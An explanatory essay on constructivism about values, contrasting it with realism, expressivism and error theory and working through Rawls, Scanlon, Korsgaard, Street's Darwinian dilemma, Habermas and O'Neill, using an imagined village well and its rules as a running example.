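# Constructivism about values, and whether values can be learned from social practice

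## What does it mean to say that values are constructed?

Constructivism about values is a family of philosophical views. Constructivists hold that there are truths about what is good, right or worth doing, and that these truths depend on how people reason, what they care about, what they would agree to or how they live together. Constructivism is part of metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, what could make them true and how anyone could know them. In *Constructivism About Reasons*, Southwood traces the idea from Plato's *Republic* through Thomas Hobbes and Immanuel Kant. The modern name comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who set out one version in his lectures *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980).

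The idea is easier to test with an imaginary village that has one well and two unwritten rules about it: people draw water in the order they arrive, and one family may never draw at all. The villagers enforce both rules in the same way, first by frowning, then by scolding, and finally by pushing the offender away from the rope. Most outsiders would accept the rule about queuing and find the ban on the family appalling. Anyone who thinks values come from people has to explain that difference or argue that it is only apparent.

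### The neighbouring positions

Moral realists hold that it is true that the villagers are wrong to keep the family from the water, and that this would stay true whatever anyone felt, thought or did about it. Expressivists hold that a person who makes this claim is voicing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. Error theorists hold that the claim is meant to describe a moral fact, but is false because there are no such facts. Relativists hold that it is true or false only by the standards of some person or group, so it may be true for a traveller and false for the village. Constructivists hold that the claim can be true, and that valuing, reasoning or agreement makes it true.

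The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* draws partly on the work of Russ Shafer-Landau to define realism in a way that helps distinguish most of these views. Realists hold that moral statements are literally true or false, that some are true, and that some of the true ones hold independently of any perspective, actual or hypothetical. Expressivists have traditionally denied that moral statements are literally true or false. Error theorists accept that they are, but deny that any are true. Constructivists usually accept the first two claims but deny that any moral truths are independent of all perspectives.

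A view's place in this scheme does not determine whether it is relativist. Among constructivists, Sharon Street accepts that two people who start from very different values may have very different reasons, while Christine Korsgaard argues that reasoning leads everyone to the same basic moral requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), some philosophers use "realism" more broadly, to include views on which moral truths depend on minds, and David Copp presents his theory, on which moral truth depends on what it would be rational for a society to choose, as both constructivist and realist. The narrower use of "realism", which requires independence, is more useful for thinking about the well, because the parties disagree about independence.

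Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* supplies the traditional test. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. If we replace the gods with people and piety with value, the realist says that we value things because they are valuable, and the constructivist says that they are valuable because we value them. The test is rough, because someone who thinks "good" means only "what I happen to want" also gives the constructivist's answer, and constructivists generally want to say something more interesting than that.

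### Where a value came from and what makes it true

The word "constructed" is used for two views that are easily confused. O'Neill (1998), in *Constructivism in ethics*, observes that some sociological writing uses it for the view that ethics is artificial, something people have put together out of social norms and attitudes. Philosophers now mostly use it for a view about how ethical principles can be justified, not about where they came from. Three questions need separating: how people came to value something (formation), what makes a claim about value true, if it is true (constitution), and how anyone finds out whether it is true (learning).

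Promising illustrates the difference between formation and constitution. A villager who promises to fetch her neighbour's water has a reason to go to the well that she lacked the day before. A reason, in this sense, is a consideration that counts in favour of doing, believing or wanting something. She created this reason by making a promise, within a custom that human beings invented. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a realist can accept all of this. But she will insist that nobody chose or agreed to the general principle that people should keep their promises. A constructivist replies that this principle too depends on what people value or would agree to. The two could agree on the entire history of promising and still disagree about what the principle depends on.

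Money fits constructivism better. A banknote is money only as long as people continue to accept it, so being money consists in that acceptance. We know this from looking at what sustains money now, and could not have inferred it from the fact that people invented money. People also invented thermometers, but that doesn't mean they decide the temperature. Even with money, we decide whether a note counts as payment, but whether a borrower ought to repay a loan may not be up to us. Games are similar to money. In *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism*, Hussain remarks that most of us are presumably constructivists about the laws of cricket, which exist because a club voted for them. A further argument is needed to show that morality is constructed in a similar way.

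Rawls's principles of justice are the ones people would agree to in an imagined situation where they do not know their own place in society. Nobody has ever been in that situation. If Rawls is right, truths about justice depend on what people would agree to in it, although no actual agreement produced them.

Suppose the queue at the well began in a drought, as a way of stopping fights, and the ban began after a feud. We would then know how both rules formed, but not whether a latecomer really ought to wait or whether the family really ought to go thirsty. An ugly origin is some reason for suspicion, but not much more. Even if a bully imposed the queue, it might still be right to wait in it.

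### A theory of principles or a theory of what value is

"Constructivism" can refer to either of two theories. One is the theory that the moral principles we ought to accept are those that people would agree to if they deliberated under suitable ideal conditions. The other is more fundamental, a metaethical theory of what it is for any claim about reasons or values to be true.

Someone who holds only the theory of principles can condemn the ban at the well on the ground that the excluded family could reasonably refuse to live under it. She need not give a constructivist explanation of why that refusal matters. She might say that fairness matters independently of what anyone thinks, which would make her a realist about the value that supports her principles. T. M. Scanlon holds roughly this combination of views. He explains wrongness by appeal to principles that no one could reasonably reject,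 but he takes truths about reasons, including reasons for rejecting a principle, as basic and unconstructed.

Rawls's claims became more modest. In 1980 he wrote that, apart from the procedure of construction, "there are no moral facts". By the 1990s his theory covered only political principles, and he hoped that citizens with quite different views about the nature of morality could share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) quotes his later concession that "not everything" is constructed, because a construction needs materials to start from. For Rawls, these include an ideal of citizens as free and equal and an ideal of society as fair cooperation.

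Metaethical constructivists must go further, because they aim to explain every reason in constructivist terms, including whatever reason we have for caring about agreement. If their account rests on even one moral ideal that it doesn't explain, a realist can argue that this ideal holds independently of any construction.

### Procedures and standpoints

Most philosophers who define constructivism define it as the view that a moral claim is true because a certain procedure would yield it. In an example from Rawls that Southwood uses, people place a series of fair bets, freely and without cheating. Whatever distribution of cash results is fair, or at least not unfair, and there is no other standard by which to check it. A criminal trial, by contrast, is a more or less reliable way of finding out whether the accused committed the crime, which is true or false regardless of the verdict. Constructivists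 of this kind think that moral truth depends on a procedure in the way that the fairness of the gamblers' winnings depends on the betting.

Hussain states the idea in general terms. The truth of a moral claim consists in nothing more than the fact that a certain outcome would result if certain people followed a certain procedure in certain conditions. The words "nothing more" distinguish this view from realism. A realist could agree that ideal deliberators would endorse every moral truth, just as a perfect court would convict all and only the guilty, but she would say that they endorse it because it is true. The word "would" also matters, because there would be hardly any moral truths if only procedures that people had actually carried out counted.

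On this view, if "Villagers ought to wait their turn at the well" is true, it is true because suitably placed villagers would settle on that rule. The difficulty is defining "suitably placed". If we describe the conditions in moral terms, for example by requiring the villagers to be fair-minded, we still have to explain what fairness is. If we describe them in purely factual terms, the villagers could agree on something dreadful.

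Partly to escape this dilemma, Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, replaces the procedure with the practical standpoint, which is the point of view of anyone who already takes some things to be good, bad, required or worthless. On her formulation, a claim about what someone ought to do is true when it follows from within that standpoint, given the facts. She illustrates this with a baseball example, in which the runner Derek Jeter is safe. She prefers to say that his being safe follows from the rules of the game and what happened on the field, rather than that it consists in a good umpire judging him safe. On her account, an umpire's mistaken call does not change whether he was safe.

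Street requires a "formal" description of the standpoint, one that specifies how a person's attitudes must fit together but leaves open what the person cares about. For example, a woman might judge that she has conclusive reason to save her life and believe that she must see a doctor at once to do it, yet see no reason to see a doctor. We can tell that she has made a mistake without deciding whether life is worth living. Similarly, a villager who values her child's health above everything, and whose child needs clean water, has a reason to go to the well even if she has not yet made the connection. Whether she has a reason to let the excluded family drink depends, on this formulation, on what else is in her standpoint. For the procedural constructivist, it depends instead on what she and her neighbours would agree to. Southwood finds both formulations inadequate and would define constructivism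 by its appeal to standards of correct reasoning.

### Is it a separate position at all?

Several critics doubt that there is anything new in metaethical constructivism. Enoch (2009), in *Can there be a global, interesting, coherent constructivism about practical reason?*, finds the view surprisingly hard even to characterize, and suspects that no version covering all practical reasons could be both coherent and distinctively constructivist. Nadeem Hussain and Nishi Shah raise a more specific challenge to Korsgaard, who argues that rational beings must value their own humanity. They ask whether this valuing is a belief, and if so what the belief is about, or whether it is something more like love. Until Korsgaard answers, they say, she has not offered a metaethics. Lenman (2012), in *Expressivism and Constructivism*, thinks their complaint is fair.

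Michael Ridge turns the challenge into an argument by elimination, which works best against Street's formulation. If the basic attitudes in a standpoint are beliefs about independent moral facts, the constructivist is a realist. If they are beliefs about one another, the account is circular. If they are more like desires, either one can follow from another, and the constructivist has taken on the expressivist's project of explaining how, or none can, and she is left with the old view that morality is a matter of what people want. Street replies that judging something to be a reason is a distinctive state of mind, neither ordinary belief nor ordinary desire, which no one can explain in simpler terms. Lenman finds that position attractive but unstable, and gladly accepts the merger with expressivism.

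Korsgaard would reject the terms of the argument. She thinks both sides assume that claims using a moral concept can be true only if the concept represents something "out there", whereas moral concepts mark out solutions to practical problems. Critics can fairly reply that some solutions are better than others, and that we would still like to know what makes them better. The critics seem to have the stronger case, at least against anyone who claims to offer a wholly new metaethics. But even if they are right, some truths about what people ought to do depend on how people live, as realists already accept in the case of promises. How many of these truths there are, and which ones, remains an open question, whatever we call the answer.

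O'Neill (2012), in *Constructivisms in ethics*, describes a related suspicion about Rawls. His critics think that any way of filling out his theory will rest either on moral claims that nobody has vindicated or on the actual ethical beliefs of some society. Rawls's defenders treat both possibilities as objections. Other philosophers accept something close to the second, and hold that at least some reasons arise from social practices. These are patterns of activity, like queuing at a well, that people sustain together and that include shared standards for doing them properly.

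### Three things a newcomer might learn

If practices do give rise to reasons, it is natural to hope that a newcomer, such as a child, a migrant or a machine, could learn what is valuable by joining in. But "learning a community's values" can mean three things, and the example of the well shows how they differ.

Descriptive learning is finding out what a community values. A traveller who spends a month in a village can do this without taking part, by watching who waits, who gets scolded and who never comes near. She can soon predict what the villagers will disapprove of, even if she despises their values.

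Acquisition means coming to hold the community's values oneself. If the traveller settles in the village, she may find after some years that she gets angry at queue-jumpers and stiffens when a child of the banned family walks past with a bucket. She might not be able to state either rule. She would acquire one as readily as the other, because the same neighbours teach both with the same frowns.

Normative learning is coming to know what is in fact valuable, or what ought to be done. For the traveller, this would mean learning that she ought to wait behind the man who came before her and, if most outsiders are right, that the villagers ought to let the family drink. An error theorist thinks there is nothing of the kind to know. A realist thinks she would be discovering something that was true before the village existed. A constructivist thinks she would be working out what the villagers would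 agree to in the right conditions, or what follows from what she already cares about.

Almost everyone would agree that she can learn much of what she should do about the queue by watching. If the villagers had drawn lots each morning instead, she would have had no reason to stand behind that man, so the practice is part of what makes it true that she should. The ban is also a practice. It may be as old as the queue and is no less firmly enforced, and a month on the bench would give her exactly the same kind of evidence for it.

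## Why deny that values exist independently of people?

Realists can simply say that the ban at the well is wrong, whatever anyone thinks of it, and constructivists need a good reason to give this up. Many constructivists start from the thought that independent moral facts would be very odd. Korsgaard adds that such facts, even if they existed, could not explain why anyone has to obey them. Realists have worked hardest to answer Street's argument, which starts from evolution.

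### The argument from queerness

The error theorist J. L. Mackie gave the first of these thoughts its best-known statement in 1977. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* divides his "argument from queerness" into a metaphysical strand and an epistemological one. The first is that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and the second is that we would need an equally unusual faculty to detect them. A villager can know exactly how deep the well is and not care. Mackie thought objective values would be different because anyone who came to know an objective good would have to want to pursue it, whatever she had wanted before.

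The strangeness of objective values does little by itself to prove that they don't exist. *The Argument from Queerness* points out that Mackie's own scientific picture of the world may include quarks and black holes, which are also strange. It reads him as appealing to economy instead, arguing that we should not believe in objective values because our best account of the world does not need them.

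Enoch, a realist, replies that we deliberate as well as explain the world. The philosopher Alex Worsnip summarizes his argument this way: we are justified in believing in some entities because we cannot explain things without them, and in irreducible truths about reasons because we cannot deliberate without them. Enoch challenges his opponents to say why only being indispensable to explanation should count. They could answer that deliberating requires less than he supposes. A villager who wonders whether to let the family drink has to assume that some answers are better than others. It is much less clear that she has to assume the better answer would be better whatever anyone valued, and a constructivist can accept the first assumption without the second.

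### Would a moral fact explain its own authority?

Korsgaard's objection would stand even if moral facts were perfectly ordinary. Suppose morality requires you to die rather than do some terrible thing, and you ask whether you really must. The realist can answer that it is true that you must, and can repeat the grounds, perhaps that the act would cause great suffering. That would help if you doubted whether morality requires the sacrifice, but not if you accept that it does and doubt whether morality's demands have any claim on you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this question is about authority and not just psychology. We might find out what would motivate people to stop deceiving one another and still not know what makes the wrongness of deception binding on them.

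Korsgaard also thinks that realists reason backwards. They believe in independent moral facts because they are already confident that people have obligations, so they cannot use those facts to restore that confidence when someone loses it.

Some realists answer that explanation has to stop somewhere. Russ Shafer-Landau holds that certain facts simply are reasons, and that nothing illuminating explains why. Korsgaard's question is hard for anyone to answer, although this reply sounds like a refusal to answer it. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) grants the realist Timothy Williamson that there are independent truths about what we ought to do and that we know many of them. He then imagines a rival standard, "ought-twin". Perhaps we ought to kill one person to save five, but ought-twin not to. Someone who knew all the facts about both standards would still have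 to decide which to follow. Learning that she ought to follow "ought" would not help, because she also ought-twin to follow "ought-twin".

Clarke-Doane says that this limits any theory, realist or not, on which claims about what we ought to do state facts. If so, it limits many forms of constructivism too. A villager can know that her village would agree, in fair conditions, to let the family drink, and still wonder why she should care. Korsgaard's objection therefore favours constructivism only if some constructivist can explain why the villager should care. Korsgaard tries to do this by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to morality.

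### Where care and fairness may have come from

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) asks how we could have come to hold true moral beliefs if moral truths are independent of us. Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on our evaluative attitudes. These include desires, approval and disapproval, judgements about reasons, and the unreflective tendency to experience one thing as calling for another.

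Care for children is the clearest case. Creatures that saw the fact that an animal was their offspring as a reason to attack it would have left few descendants. Street thinks our ancestors inherited basic tendencies, like a bird's pull towards feeding its chicks or a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its young demands a response, rather than the judgement that parents should look after their children. People's considered judgements differ mostly because of culture and upbringing. Language and reflection came much later, and the judgements that people then formed broadly followed these tendencies, though people can also reject a tendency on reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that killing another male's young was called for, females would not hold it against them for long, and our considered morality would presumably be very different.

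To explain fairness, Street appeals to the biological theory of reciprocal altruism, which holds that animals that return help tend to do better than those that do not. Chimpanzees seem to treat another chimpanzee's grooming or food-sharing as a reason to help it in turn. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, adds the problem of shared goods. Everyone in a village is better off if everyone helps keep the well clear of silt, but each villager is better off still if the others do the digging. A rule that everyone must dig, with scolding for those who stay at home, lets more people cooperate on larger tasks.

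The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello ties morality to what he calls shared intentionality, the human ability to form joint intentions and joint commitments. When two people have agreed to dig together, each has grounds to complain if the other wanders off, and a more general norm might plausibly grow from such complaints. In *The Ethical Project*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher gives a compatible account, in which our ancestors cared about one another enough to live in small bands but not enough to do so smoothly, and began to make rules to remedy the failures of their altruism.

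Much of this is conjecture, as Street herself says. She argues only that her conclusion follows if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she describes them. To support this premise, she points out that similar basic values appear across times and cultures, and that some of our attitudes resemble those of other primates. But not every widespread trait is an adaptation. Maclure says that his account of the first norms falls well short of proof. He also notes that rules for getting along inside a group seem to have developed together with hostility to people outside it. If that is right, cooperation helps to explain the queue at the well and may also help to explain the ban.

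### The Darwinian dilemma

Suppose the evolutionary story is roughly right. Street asks how the realist thinks these selective pressures were related, if at all, to the independent moral truths. The realist can say that they were unrelated or that they were related.

If natural selection shaped our values with no connection to independent truths about value, our values could match those truths only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A creature could have countless different values, including the view that plants matter more than people, or that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the values that helped our ancestors reproduce were also the true ones. Most of our moral beliefs would therefore probably be false, perhaps including the belief that parents should care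 for their children.

Street argues that thinking about our values may not correct them, because we always rely on some values when we assess others. A villager who decides that the ban is unfair is relying on her sense of fairness, which has the same kind of history as her suspicion of outsiders. If selection distorted all the values we started with, it also distorted the ones we use to correct the rest.

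The realist does better to say that natural selection and moral truth were related, most obviously because our ancestors benefited from grasping moral truths, as they did from noticing predators. Street calls this the tracking account and insists on judging it as a scientific hypothesis. On the rival adaptive link account, evaluative judgements helped our ancestors because of the behaviour they produced, whether or not the judgements were true. A reflex that pulls your hand away from a hot surface links a circumstance to a useful response. The judgement that you should help those who have helped you does the same, with more flexibility. Parents who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and more of their children survived as a result.

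Street thinks the adaptive link account is a much better explanation than the tracking account. It is simpler, since it does not need independent moral truths. It is also clearer, because we can see why noticing a predator helps us survive, but not why noticing an independent moral truth would. And it explains more, including attitudes that many of us now think mistaken. For example, people have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which is what we would expect if this tendency directed help to relatives and to those likely to return it. The tracking account has no comparable explanation, unless the realist says that outsiders really do matter less.

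The argument is strongest against realists who think that moral truths have no causes or effects. Other realists think that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, perhaps facts about what helps people to flourish, and natural facts can affect survival. Street replies that we have to use our values to work out which natural facts are the moral ones, so the same question arises about those values. Artiga (2015) responds to the argument more directly in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, claiming that the tracking account is a better hypothesis than its reputation suggests and that the three main objections to it fail.

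Another suggestion is that moral knowledge, like our knowledge of astrophysics, is a by-product of abilities that evolved because they were useful for other things. Street answers that grasping moral truths would take a highly specialized capacity, which is no more likely to arise by accident than a fully formed eye. A realist could reasonably deny that it takes anything so special. If ordinary reasoning is enough for astrophysics, it might be enough for ethics. But astronomers reason from observations that stars helped to cause, whereas moral reasoning starts from values, and the realist still has to explain why those values should be even approximately true.

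### Third-factor replies

Street claims that a realist who accepts a relation has to accept the tracking account. Several realists have tried to show that there is another option. Some third factor might explain both why we have certain values and why those values are correct, just as two clocks can keep the same time without affecting each other if one clockmaker set them both.

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch accepts that realists need to explain how we have access to independent truths about reasons. His own explanation assumes that survival is usually good. Natural selection gave us attitudes that favour whatever helps us survive, so on that assumption many of them are roughly correct, even though our ancestors never detected any moral truths. Erik Wielenberg argues that believing you have rights takes a fairly sophisticated mind, and suggests that having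 such a mind is enough to give you rights. Evolution gave us such minds, so it is no accident that our belief that we have rights is true.

Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, assumes that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. Selection led our ancestors to enjoy what helped them to reproduce, such as nourishing food and the welfare of their children, and people came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is good, then these things are good at least partly because they are pleasant, and evolution has made us value things that it also made good for us. If pleasure is not usually good and pain is not usually bad, then we are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, and wrong about much else. Most or many of our evaluative beliefs would then really be false, so it is no objection to realism that it implies this.

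This works better for care than for fairness. Parents take pleasure in their children's welfare, but Skarsaune himself says the tendency to repay good with good and harm with harm seems unrelated to pleasure and pain. He argues that such tendencies have less influence on what people come to believe, since Christian ethics, for instance, forbids repaying harm with harm. This is some evidence that people can reject the tendency, but it doesn't show whether those who keep it or those who reject it are right about fairness.

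Street had anticipated the appeal to pain. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. Street argues that if a sensation nobody minds can still count as pain, it is implausible that pain is always a reason to stop it. If pain must instead be something the sufferer is unreflectively disposed to treat as bad, then its badness depends on an evaluative attitude. Skarsaune objects that Street conflates disliking a sensation with judging it to be bad. Realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit claim that someone in agony who judges that her agony is not bad is making a mistake. They never claimed that the badness of pain is independent of whether anyone dislikes it. Skarsaune seems to have the stronger argument.

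In later papers such as *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It*, Street argues more generally that third-factor replies beg the question. The question was whether selection had given us reliable values, and the realist answers it by relying on one of those values. A philosopher among the lion-like people could do the same. He would assume that spreading one's own line is good, observe that selection had made his people value it, and conclude that selection had led them to a correct value.

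Realists can point out that nobody can defend a basic source of belief without relying on it. We check our eyesight by looking, for example. Realists can also argue, as Katia Vavova has, that a critic needs some idea of what the moral truth is to show that our values are probably wrong. If we set aside all our evaluative beliefs, we have no grounds for thinking that the truth differs from what evolution led us to believe. Street has a partial answer to the point about eyesight, because predators are part of the best explanation of why people believe that there are predators, while moral truths are not part of the best explanation of people's values. The third-factor replies seem good enough to protect a realist who already trusts some of her values, but they give no reason to trust those values to anyone who doubts that independent moral truths and human values are related.

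### The comparison with mathematics

If moral truths are suspect because they have no effects, then mathematical truths, which have no effects either, should also be suspect, and few people want to give up arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon thinks that careful reasoning about reasons settles which reasons there are, just as careful mathematics settles which mathematical claims are true, and that no further question remains about whether such things "really" exist.

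A common reply is that getting arithmetic right helped our ancestors survive. Someone who sees two leopards enter a cave and one leave, and concludes that the cave is empty, may get eaten because he is wrong. Clarke-Doane objects that what matters to his survival is that a leopard is still in the cave, and we can state that using only logic and facts about leopards, without treating numbers as independent objects. If Clarke-Doane is right, evolution gives no more support to realism about mathematics than to realism about morality.

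Perhaps comparing values with mathematics should make us less realist about both. Maclure, who is a constructivist about values, suggests that mathematical structures may also be something people devised to understand a world that does not already contain them. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because we can easily describe creatures who flourish with values quite unlike ours, such as lions, but it is much harder to describe creatures who flourish while thinking that two leopards minus one leaves none.

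Reasons for belief make a more awkward comparison for Street. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to her: if the dilemma refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and it is very hard to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street says in a note that she thinks the dilemma can be extended in this way. But then the force of both the evidence for evolution and her own argument must also depend in some way on the attitudes of the people assessing them.

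### Do constructivists escape?

Street thinks the argument from natural selection does less harm to constructivism than to the view that values exist independently of people, even though constructivists build moral truth out of attitudes that selection shaped. Selection could have led our values away from the truth only if there were an independent truth for them to match. On her view, truths about value depend on the attitudes we have, however we came to have them. Nothing was valuable until creatures began to value things, which they did because those that valued things tended to survive. Our belief that breaking our bones is bad is therefore not true by coincidence, because on this view it is bad only if we judge it to be bad and that judgement withstands scrutiny in light of our other values.

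People can still be mistaken about values on this view. Street uses the example of a constructivist who appeals to reflective equilibrium, the state people would reach if they adjusted their principles and particular judgements until these supported one another. A villager might think that the family being outsiders is a reason to keep them from the well. She is mistaken if she would give up that judgement in reaching reflective equilibrium. If she would keep it, this constructivist has to say that, for her, it is not a mistake.

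A sharper version of the charge is that constructivists must rely on their evolved values to argue for constructivism. Street replies by imagining an alien investigator whose values are entirely different from ours. The alien could still follow the Darwinian argument and accept the same theory for the same reasons, so the argument cannot depend on human values in particular. Street assumes that the alien shares our standards for what to believe. She admits that this is a complication, because she thinks those standards are open to the same dilemma, but she does not pursue it.

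Her escape from the dilemma suits constructivists who are content to start from whatever values people happen to have. Constructivists who give fairness a special place, and say that everyone is bound by what people would agree to in fair conditions, must also explain why fairness, itself an evolved value, should govern the others. If they answer that fairness matters independently of what anyone values, they face the dilemma themselves.

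### Realism in doubt

Street observes that the argument would work for any influence on our values, not just evolution, provided the influence is extensive enough and its effects have a good scientific explanation that does not refer to moral truth. Upbringing is an obvious candidate. The villagers' frowns explain why a child who grows up there thinks latecomers should wait, and the explanation does not require that they really should.

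If the argument works, a realist has to give up either the independence of moral truth or much of her confidence that she knows any. It does not prove that there are no independent moral truths, just as a boat drifting at random is no evidence that Bermuda does not exist. A realist could accept that independent moral truths exist and that we have probably missed them. An error theorist could accept every step and conclude that nothing is valuable. Street avoids both conclusions by assuming that many of our evaluative judgements are true. Few people would disagree, but this is a further premise that the evolutionary story does not supply.

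Even with that premise, the dilemma does not settle how attitudes make anything valuable. Street herself appeals to each individual's values. Someone who accepts her case against realism could instead hold that moral truth depends on what people would agree to, or on the practices they share.

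## Could values be what people would agree to under fair conditions?

Nearly all the villagers accept the ban, so if moral truth depends on agreement, it can't depend on the agreement they have actually reached. John Rawls, T. M. Scanlon, Jürgen Habermas and Onora O'Neill each describe better conditions for agreeing, or for reasoning with one another. They disagree about what those conditions are and how much of morality the conditions can explain.

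### Rawls's original position

In Rawls's imagined situation, the original position, people choose principles for the main institutions of their society. They are rational in a fairly thin sense, meaning that they take effective means to their ends and want what Rawls calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful to people with almost any aims. To prevent the strong from bargaining for better terms, Rawls puts everyone behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about human life but not their own family, wealth, talents or religion. They must also choose principles that are stated in general terms, apply to everyone and will be known to everyone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Constructivism*, these constraints represent reasonableness, the willingness to propose fair terms and keep to them as long as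 others do.

Rawls thinks that, with so much at stake and so little known, each chooser would pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He argues that they would settle on two principles. The first is that everyone has the same basic liberties. The second is that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if the better positions are open to all on fair terms and the inequalities benefit the worst off as much as possible.

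Rawls did not design his procedure for village rules, but it can be applied to the ban. The choosers cannot consider the ban in its present form, because it singles out a particular family. The villagers might reword it to bar descendants of anyone who lost a feud from drawing water. That version is general enough to consider, but choosers behind the veil of ignorance do not know their own ancestry. If the excluded family makes up five of the village's 200 people, each chooser has one chance in forty of being excluded. A chooser who compares worst outcomes will reject the ban, since going without water is much worse than standing in a longer queue.

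She might instead weigh the outcomes by their probability, as the economist John Harsanyi argued she should. Suppose the ban makes life better by one unit for each of the other 195 villagers and worse by 30 units for each member of the family. Her expected gain is (195 × 1 − 5 × 30) / 200, or 0.225 units, so she would accept the ban. She would reject it only if exclusion cost each member of the family more than 39 units. Thirst may well be that bad, but the family's protection would then depend on the size of the harms and benefits. The veil makes the choosers impartial, but only the rule about worst outcomes guarantees that they will not risk serious harm to a small minority for the sake of small gains to everyone else.

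Rawls soon had doubts about what such an argument could establish. Milo (1995) points out in *Contractarian Constructivism* that even in the 1980 lectures Rawls preferred to call first principles reasonable rather than true, and that by 1985 he wanted to avoid the problem of truth altogether. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls wrote that he had not constructed the original position itself, which is "simply laid out". He drew its starting points from ideas already present in the public culture of a democracy. That suits a theory meant only for citizens who already think of one another as free and equal, but it leaves him with much less to say to a village whose members don't.

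### Scanlon's test

Scanlon's theory covers what individuals owe to each other, and the people seeking agreement know who they are. On his account, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement", in the formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

Suikkanen (2017), in *Contractualism as Restricted Constructivism*, explains how to test whether someone can reasonably reject a set of principles. For each set, we imagine a world like ours except that almost everyone has internalised those principles. We then look at the lives people lead there and what makes them burdensome, such as injury, having no control over what happens to you, or being unable to rely on what others tell you. The person with the most burdensome life can reasonably reject the principles if some alternative would leave nobody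 with a burden that heavy.

The heaviest burden under the ban falls on the family, who have to carry water from a distant river or go thirsty, while the heaviest burden without it is a longer wait each morning. The family can therefore reasonably reject the ban. The numbers we worried about in Rawls's case make no difference here, because under this test we compare one person's burden with another's and never add up the small gains of 195 people.

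A villager may answer that the family don't deserve the water. Whether this matters depends on how he has to treat their reasons. The philosopher Gerald Gaus holds that a moral rule must be one that each person has sufficient reason, by his own standards, to prefer to no rule on the matter. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, objects that a single person who thinks others unworthy could then block any requirement to help them. On Scanlon's own view, the villager has to weigh the family's reasons against his own. Darwall's *Contractualism, Root and Branch* quotes Scanlon as saying that a person could reasonably reject a form of argument that gave his well-being "no weight". The family could reasonably reject the villager's answer on this ground if it rests on contempt for them.

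The same comparison can require a great deal of people who are well off. If the next village's well has run dry, its inhabitants have a strong objection to any principle that lets their neighbours refuse to share their water or give up free time to help. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argues that, in the world as it is, nobody could reasonably reject an extremely demanding principle of aid. Scanlon counts this as a problem, since his theory seems to require more than most of us believe we owe. But it also suggests that his test does not simply restate the moral opinions he already held.

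Scanlon does not try to construct reasons themselves, because a procedure for deciding what counts as a reason would have to start from some judgements about reasons that it had not produced. Suikkanen argues for the same limit with an example. The men who raped and killed a young woman in Delhi in 2012 had sufficient reason not to, and they would have had it even if everyone around them had approved. A constructivist could define good deliberation so that anyone who denies this is deliberating badly, but then she is relying on the reason to define the procedure. If she requires only that deliberators be informed and consistent, a man could meet that standard and might still see no reason to stop. Street accepts that result, but most people won't, and for them the argument is a good reason to confine construction to right and wrong.

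This also affects Scanlon's answer to Korsgaard's question about why morality binds us, which is that we have good reason to want to live with others on terms we can justify to them. Some critics find this too shallow, and he replies that he doesn't see how anyone could go deeper. He has some regrets about the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality is based on agreement, when he thinks it is based on facts about the reasons people have.

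### Habermas and O'Neill

Habermas objects that a villager could apply Rawls's or Scanlon's test alone, even though people misjudge what matters to others and sometimes what matters to themselves. His principle of discourse, (D), is that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve of it as a participant in a practical discourse, meaning a discussion about what to do in which nobody is shut out or threatened and only the better argument counts. His principle of universalisation, (U), specifies that everyone affected must be able to accept freely what would follow for each person's interests if people generally observed the norm. To find out whether the ban is valid, the villagers would have to invite the family to a meeting and listen to them.

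O'Neill bases justification on a conception of reason, without relying on agreement. Her later *Constructivism vs. Contractualism* (2003) suggests, as a first approximation, that this distinguishes constructivists from contractualists, who base justification on some sort of agreement. She starts from the claim that human beings are vulnerable, depend on one another, and have no instinct or common authority that coordinates them in advance. To reason with one another, they have to offer reasons that the others could understand and adopt as their own. "We have always done it this way" is not such a reason for someone who does not already accept the custom.

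O'Neill argues that a group cannot coherently adopt a principle for all its members if that principle destroys or undermines the agency of some of them. This rules out principles of injuring, coercing and deceiving. She does not think this test settles every moral question, and she expects particular cases to need further argument. But she assumes much less than Rawls does about what people want or how they would choose.

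### The Euthyphro dilemma

Russ Shafer-Landau objects to all such theories with an argument modeled on Socrates' question to Euthyphro. He argues that if the procedure has no moral constraints built into it, its results are arbitrary, and if it has some, at least one moral truth existed before anyone used the procedure.

Suppose the villagers and the family are calm, well informed and consistent, and nothing else constrains them. Because the villagers could easily drive the family out, the family might agree to go without the well in return for being allowed to stay. Everyone has reasoned well and consented, but the result only reflects who is stronger. To prevent this, we could add a veil of ignorance or require each person to give the others' interests some weight. The natural answer to why strength should not count is that it would be unfair, and we seem to have known this before the procedure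 began.

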